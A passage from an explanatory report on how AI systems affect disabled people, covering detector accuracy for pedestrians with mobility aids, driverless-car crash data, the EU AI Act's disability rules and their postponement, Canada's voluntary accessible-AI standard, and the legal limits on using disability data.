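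Two recent studies measured detection. In *DiverSim* (2025), Iñiguez de Gordoa, Hormaetxea and colleagues ran YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on 1,000 computer-generated images of a crossing in sunshine, seen from a stationary car. The model had been trained on a general photo collection, with no extra training on mobility aids. Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers in a Montreal car park and trained seven detectors on the footage. The table shows the share of pedestrians that YOLOv5 found in the first study and the average precision of YOLOX, the best detector overall in the second. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding people, labelling them correctly and drawing an accurate box around them, so the two columns are not comparable.

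| Pedestrian | Found by YOLOv5, no extra training | YOLOX after training, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No mobility aid | 70.9% | 44.1 |
| White cane | 74.2% | not tested |
| Walking stick or cane | 68.8% | 8.8 |
| Crutches | 72.5% | not tested |
| Walker, while walking | not tested | 34.4 |
| Wheelchair, self-propelled | 51.3% | 72.2 |

Without extra training, the detector missed almost half of the wheelchair users and 29% of people without a mobility aid. In the second study, wheelchair users were among the easiest to detect. This supports the view that the weakness comes from a lack of training examples and that developers can correct it, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove this.

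The score for cane users is low partly because the detectors often labelled them as pedestrians without an aid, since a cane is thin and hard to see. A car that makes this mistake still detects a person but may expect them to cross faster than they can. *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (Ohn-Bar, 2023) reported that leading models failed on people with mobility aids, with scores for canes of at most 8% in an open competition.

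Neither study shows how often a driverless taxi would miss someone. The first used artificial images and a small detector from 2020. In the second, graduate students played the mobility-aid users, with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, and the camera was on a pole four metres up. The detectors may have learned to recognise those three wheelchairs better than wheelchairs in general. Neither study gives a separate result for anyone moving backwards.

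A car also has more than one chance to detect a person, but a detector that fails because of someone's posture will tend to keep failing from frame to frame. If the frames were independent, a detector that missed a wheelchair user 49% of the time would miss them in ten consecutive frames less than once in a thousand times. Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, which can register a solid object even when the software can't identify it. Tesla relies on cameras, so its cars depend more on the detector. Only the companies can test the whole system, and Heydarian and colleagues ask them to do so with a wide range of disabled people and to publish the results.

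### Crashes, near misses and blocked pavements

*Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports that a July 2026 study by the US insurers' safety institute found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo itself estimates that its cars had prevented injuries to at least 841 people over 270 million miles by the end of June. Disabled pedestrians may well benefit too, but these figures combine all road users and would hardly change if wheelchair users fared worse.

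Disabled people may also be more exposed to traffic than their numbers suggest. In comments to the federal vehicle-safety agency in February 2026, the American Foundation for the Blind (2026) said that disabled people may depend more than others on walking and public transport because they face barriers to using private cars.

That agency's Standing General Order requires operators to report certain crashes. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one such report. In July 2026 a car hit a cyclist in Miami Beach, and the bicycle slid into a stationary Waymo. The company had to report this because the cyclist went to hospital. The order is a sensible way to find serious injuries, but it covers only crashes, so it misses cases where a wheelchair user swerves to avoid a car that has not detected them and there is no contact.

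Few incidents involving disabled pedestrians are well documented. Apart from the self-driving bus collision, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues list delivery robots that blocked wheelchair users. These cases show that stopping, a machine's usual response to uncertainty, is not always safe for everyone. If a robot stops at the foot of a kerb ramp, someone on foot can step round it, but a wheelchair user crossing towards the ramp has to wait in the road until it moves.

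## Rules for all three routes in the European Union and Canada

Most of the laws disabled people have relied on deal with one kind of system at a time, such as a website, a hiring tool or a taxi. Two newer instruments set rules for AI in general and mention disability. The EU's AI Act is binding and carries fines, but its main protections for disabled people cover only systems it classes as high-risk, and they don't apply until December 2027. A Canadian national standard published in December 2025 covers all three routes in detail, but it is voluntary.

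### The UN convention

Both instruments draw on the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006. Canada ratified it in 2010, and the EU has joined it alongside its member states. Governments that join must prohibit disability discrimination and work to make information technology accessible. Article 4 also requires them to consult disabled people closely, through their representative organisations, on laws and policies that affect disabled people. The convention binds governments, not companies, so a blind customer can't use it to sue a software maker and has to rely on the rules that governments write.

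The AI Act refers to the convention in its preamble. Recital 80 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls for universal design in all new technologies and for providers to build in accessibility "by design". Recitals explain a law but impose no duties, and the article that requires accessibility by design covers only high-risk systems.

The Canadian standard lists 14 articles of the convention that it aligns with. Article 4 is not among them, but the standard still requires more consultation than the AI Act does. Organisations must seek disabled people's views when they plan, buy, customise and monitor an AI system, and must pay those who test it. The AI Act's preamble suggests only that public bodies could involve representatives of affected groups when they assess a system's impact.

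### The ban on exploiting disability

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour and it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this ban and the related one on manipulative techniques protect people's ability to make their own decisions.

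If a companion app inferred from a user's messages that she was in a manic episode and then offered her loans, it would probably be illegal. The effect is enough, even if nobody designed the app to target manic users. An app that misreads the dose on a medicine box could do as much harm, but it doesn't exploit a vulnerability to change what the user does.

The ban covers a serious but narrow kind of harm. It would not have stopped a care formula like the one in Arkansas, a fraud score like the one in France, or an overlay that mislabels a steak. Among the incidents that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues collected, the chatbot that showed self-harm themes to an autistic teenager comes closest to what the ban covers. But a regulator would still have to show that the chatbot exploited the teenager's disability and did not simply respond badly to a young user.

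### Benefits, care hours and job applications

The AI Act puts most of its duties on high-risk systems. *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the uses that count as high-risk. They include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits and services, and systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The list also covers software that monitors workers' performance, like the program that scored D.K.'s calls at Intuit, and software that monitors exams for cheating, which has flagged autistic students' movements.

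The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of guidance on the list, gives two examples similar to the cases in Arkansas and France. One is a system that local authorities use to distribute limited hours of home care. The other flags benefit applications for a human case handler to investigate further. The Commission classes the second system as high-risk because the flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal. CNAF's defence that a person makes the decision would therefore not exempt its score.

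CNAF could still argue that its model is too simple to be AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some established uses of logistic regression. The argument looks weak because CNAF derived its multipliers from audit data instead of setting them by hand. It would be stronger for a care formula in which officials chose every point and threshold.

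The Act also exempts listed systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. The Commission's example is software that transcribes and summarises a conversation between a case handler and someone applying for a benefit. It is exempt if the handler is present and can check the summary. This is reasonable for most applicants, but the handler's check is weakest for the people whose speech the software recognises least accurately. An applicant with severe dysarthria, for example, may be hard for both the software and the handler to understand, and a handler who is unsure what the applicant said may trust the transcript.

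Providers of high-risk systems must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess a listed system's impact on fundamental rights before they deploy it. So must users of credit-scoring software and of tools that price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys interview software does not have to make this assessment.

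The assessment describes who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong and what the body will do about it. The 2026 amendment lets a body reuse parts of its data protection assessment, and requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire. A questionnaire would probably not have found the error in Arkansas that gave people with cerebral palsy too few care hours, because the official filling it in would not have known about the error. Running sample cases through the software, or asking an organisation of people with cerebral palsy to check the results, might have revealed it. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether the assessments are adequate for vulnerable groups, and argues that AI can affect more than the 23 rights the Act names.

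Article 77 lets national authorities that enforce non-discrimination law, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation about a high-risk system from the market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises such systems. If necessary, the regulator must request it from the company or agency. In France, campaigners spent years getting CNAF to release old versions of its code. An ombudsman with this power could ask for the documentation of the version in use.

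### Which parts apply now

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed them. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national regulators were not ready and that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected.

| Rule | Applies from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting disability | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
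| Accessible notice that a person is dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring and benefits | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |
| Public authorities' older high-risk systems | 2 August 2030 | unchanged |

The accessibility duty and the impact assessments are both part of the high-risk rules, so disabled people have to wait for both. Until then, they depend on the ban, national discrimination law and data protection law.

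Some systems may never have to comply. A private company's high-risk system that is on the market before the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment, this exemption covers the type and model, so a supplier that sold one copy of an interview tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same tool to new employers for years. Suppliers often update their software, so whether these tools stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying AI model as a significant change. They should, since a new model can alter the results for every group.

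Systems that public authorities use have no such permanent exemption, but the older ones have until August 2030 to comply. A French claimant could therefore face a risk score for more than three and a half years before the Act's high-risk duties apply to it, unless CNAF significantly redesigns the model after December 2027.

### The gap in the accessibility duty

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* reproduces the duties of companies that provide high-risk systems. The last on the list is to comply with the accessibility requirements of two EU directives, one on public bodies' websites and apps, the other the European Accessibility Act.

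How much this duty adds is disputed. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the AI Act sets no technical accessibility standard of its own, and concludes that the duty applies only where a high-risk system already falls within the scope of EU accessibility law. On this reading, a city's benefits portal is covered because it is a public body's website, but a private employer's video interview may not be, because a job applicant is not a consumer buying one of the services in the European Accessibility Act. On the other reading, the AI Act extends the directives' requirements to every high-risk system. Recital 80 supports this, since it refers to full compliance and to access for everyone who uses AI or may be affected by it. The second reading would benefit an applicant who can't operate an interview platform with a screen reader, but no court has yet chosen between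 the two.

Even under the broader reading, the duty does not cover most assistive AI and general-purpose systems, because it applies only to high-risk systems. ChatGPT is not high-risk when someone uses it to plan a holiday, and an app that describes photos to blind people does not appear in Annex III. Unless regulators treat such an app as a medical device, its maker has no duty under Article 16 to make it accessible or to test its accuracy for blind users.

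The AI Act imposes one small accessibility duty on ordinary chatbots. Under Article 50, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and the notice must meet the applicable accessibility requirements, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. This has applied since 2 August 2026, according to BSI's *EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Obligations* (2026). A blind user in the EU is therefore entitled to an accessible notice that a chatbot is a machine, but the AI Act doesn't require the file upload button to have a label. The European Accessibility Act may cover the button if the chatbot is part of an online shop or a consumer bank.

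Driverless taxis fall outside the accessibility duty in Article 16 of the AI Act for another reason. Separate EU law governs vehicle approval, and only a few other articles of the Act apply to products of that kind.

The argument for limiting the accessibility duty to high-risk systems is that it spares small developers from having to follow every rule for a harmless product. That is a good reason to limit documentation and outside checks, but a weaker reason to limit accessibility requirements. A missing button label is easy to fix, and a chatbot that a disabled person can't open excludes them even if its answers pose no risk to anyone else.

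### What the Canadian standard requires

Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal corporation set up under the Accessible Canada Act, published *CAN-ASC-6.2:2025- Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, chaired the standard's 17-member committee. Its members included people from the European Disability Forum, Adobe, Statistics Canada and several universities. The corporation's rules reserve at least 30% of the places on its committees for disabled people. Treviranus's centre prepared the draft, according to its *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*.

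The standard defines an AI system broadly, as technology that uses data about people or their surroundings to perform tasks automatically or semi-automatically. A points formula for care hours would probably count, even if officials wrote all of it. The main requirements apply to all three routes, whatever a system's risk level.

The interface and output of general-purpose systems must both meet EN 301 549, the technical standard that European law also uses. The same applies to tools that developers build with AI.

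For assistive AI, an organisation considering an AI tool as an accommodation must first evaluate it with the person who will use it. In the standard's sign language example, a hospital that offers a deaf patient an automatic interpreter must let the patient choose a human one at any time. This addresses the forced adoption of assistive technology that Wang and colleagues found in their review.

For decision tools, organisations must report results separately for disabled people and keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers. They must halt a system that no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria. They may not use AI-assisted decisions on disabled people without their informed consent and an alternative that is as available, timely, cheap and convenient. Under these rules, a woman in the position of Tammy Dobbs in Arkansas could have refused the formula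 and asked for a nurse who understood cerebral palsy.

That right would be expensive, because an agency that replaced its nurses with a formula to save money would still have to keep enough of them for everyone who opted out. If most people opted out, the formula would save very little. The right would also give the agency a reason to make its formula good enough that people choose it.

Some requirements look impractical. For example, organisations must tell national disability organisations about every AI system they intend to use, whether or not it affects disabled people. A bank would have to send a notice about a new spam filter, and the small staff of a disability charity would have to find the important notices among thousands.

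Baker Botts' *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, notes that no authority in Canada can enforce the standard. Accessibility Standards Canada can recommend that the responsible minister make it mandatory, but a mandatory standard would apply only to federally regulated organisations, such as banks, airlines and federal departments. The provinces run most home care and regulate most employers. For now, the standard is most likely to have influence through contracts, since a government department could refuse to buy a system that doesn't meet it.

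### When a harm is too rare to prove

The standard uses the term "statistical discrimination" for the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average, whereas economists use it for judging an individual by the average of their group. The harm the standard describes remains even when the data represent everyone in the right proportions.

Suppose 1,000 people give identical answers on a care questionnaire, but 990 need 20 hours of care a week and ten, who have a rare condition, need 50. A model that minimises squared error will give everyone the average, 20.3 hours. Doubling the data in the same proportions does not change this, and counting each of the ten people ten times raises the figure only to about 22.8 hours. A question that identified the condition would solve the problem. But if the ten people had ten different conditions, the agency would need ten more questions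 and would have to know in advance what to ask.

Treviranus argues that the usual tests of harm have the same flaw as the models. A risk assessment that adds up benefits and harms will approve a system that helps thousands of people a little and hurts ten badly. If the assessment requires statistical proof, it may miss those ten entirely. Suppose a voice system for ordering medicines fails 2% of its users, and one of the four customers with a rare speech condition can't use it. At a failure rate of 2%, the chance of at least one failure among four people is about 8%, which misses the usual 5% cut-off, so an analyst would report no significant difference. If the true failure rate for people with the condition were 25%, this test would detect the problem only about a quarter of the time.

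Under the standard, organisations must give priority to the risks to disabled people and may not judge a system solely by its effect on the majority. They must also consider how small harms add up for one person. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm, they may not use "lack of quantifiable certainty" as a reason to delay protection. Environmental law uses the same precautionary reasoning.

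A rule without a measurable threshold is hard to enforce. The standard requires organisations' AI systems to perform "comparably" for disabled people but gives no figure, so a company with an error rate of 4% for disabled users and 2% for others could claim to comply. The FTC was able to act against accessiBe because the company had promised compliance with WCAG, which anyone could test. The standard's introduction states that precise, testable specifications are best for compliance and that more technical guidance will follow. The standard also requires organisations to set thresholds for unacceptable harm together with national disability organisations.

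Treviranus has often illustrated her argument with the story of a simulated driverless car and a woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards. Stories are a poor substitute for thresholds, and outsiders cannot check this one.

Treviranus is right that significance tests fail very small groups, but regulators can get round the problem by checking the alternative to the AI system instead of measuring the harm. An inspector can't establish an error rate from four customers, but can check whether each of them could reach a human pharmacist and whether that took longer than the voice system takes for everyone else. The duty to make reasonable adjustments already works this way, since it applies even if only one person is at a substantial disadvantage.

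The standard has a related problem with privacy. It requires organisations to produce separate results for disabled people and to make re-identification impossible, but it also notes that disability data are so distinctive that people are easy to identify. An organisation can hardly publish a result for a group of four without identifying someone.

### May a system know who is disabled?

Checking a system for unfairness and adjusting it for a disabled person both require knowing who is disabled. Binns and Kirkham identify a conflict in UK law, where data protection law restricts using a person's disability status as an input to an automated decision about them, but equality law may in practice require it.

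A timed hiring test shows the difference between using this information in training and using it for each decision. Suppose the software scores applicants by subtracting the minutes they take from 100, and the pass mark is 60. An applicant who takes 30 minutes scores 70 and passes, while an equally able applicant who takes 60 minutes because she uses a screen reader scores 40 and fails.

If the developer has disability data only while building the system, it can use the data to find the gap and make time count for less. Halving the weight on time changes the scores to 85 and 70. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, but the second applicant still fails if the employer raises the pass mark to 75 to keep the shortlist short. Ignoring time altogether closes the gap, but the employer then loses any information that speed gives about the other applicants. If the software instead has a record that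 the second applicant uses a screen reader, it can halve her minutes and give her a score of 70.

Equality law permits both methods. Under section 13 of the Equality Act, a nondisabled person cannot claim discrimination merely because an organisation treats disabled people more favourably. Developers are often advised to use a protected characteristic in training or testing but hide it when the system makes decisions. Withholding information about disability at that stage can rule out the adjustment that the law requires.

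Data protection law generally treats information about a disability as health data, which organisations may use only on specific legal grounds. One ground in Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 allows them to use it to review whether groups receive equal treatment, but not to make decisions about a particular person. Testing a model for unequal results is therefore usually lawful with safeguards, and retraining it to correct those results probably is too. Using the data in individual decisions requires another ground, such as the applicant's explicit consent or the employer's duties under employment law, which include making adjustments.

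A decision with no meaningful human involvement faces a further restriction. When Binns and Kirkham wrote in 2021, such a decision could use health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. The UK Parliament relaxed the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept strict limits on those that rely on health data and other sensitive information, so the conflict remains.

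Consent works poorly in hiring because an applicant who fears rejection can hardly give it freely. An employer can avoid much of this difficulty by having a person grant the adjustment and giving the software only the result, such as a time limit of 60 minutes instead of 30, so that the software doesn't need a diagnosis. In the EU, even the time limit might count as sensitive data, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a protected fact receive the same protection.

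The EU has since made it easier to test for bias. The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a specific right to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a, added by the July 2026 amendment, extends that right to companies that make or use any AI system, including chatbots and image describers. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass them to anyone else, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias.

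These safeguards protect people who could lose a job if their disability became known, but they work badly for rare conditions. If two developers each have five users with the same condition, they can't combine their data under Article 4a, and a developer that has deleted its data has to ask people again when the next model arrives. The article also expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, so the maker of an ordinary chatbot may now check how it works for disabled users but doesn't have to.

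Article 4a covers finding and correcting bias, and does not authorise using disability data in an ordinary decision about one applicant. EU employment law has required reasonable accommodation for disabled workers and applicants since 2000, so employers there face the same conflict as those in Britain. An employer that wants its software to take account of an applicant's screen reader still needs a legal basis under general data protection law.
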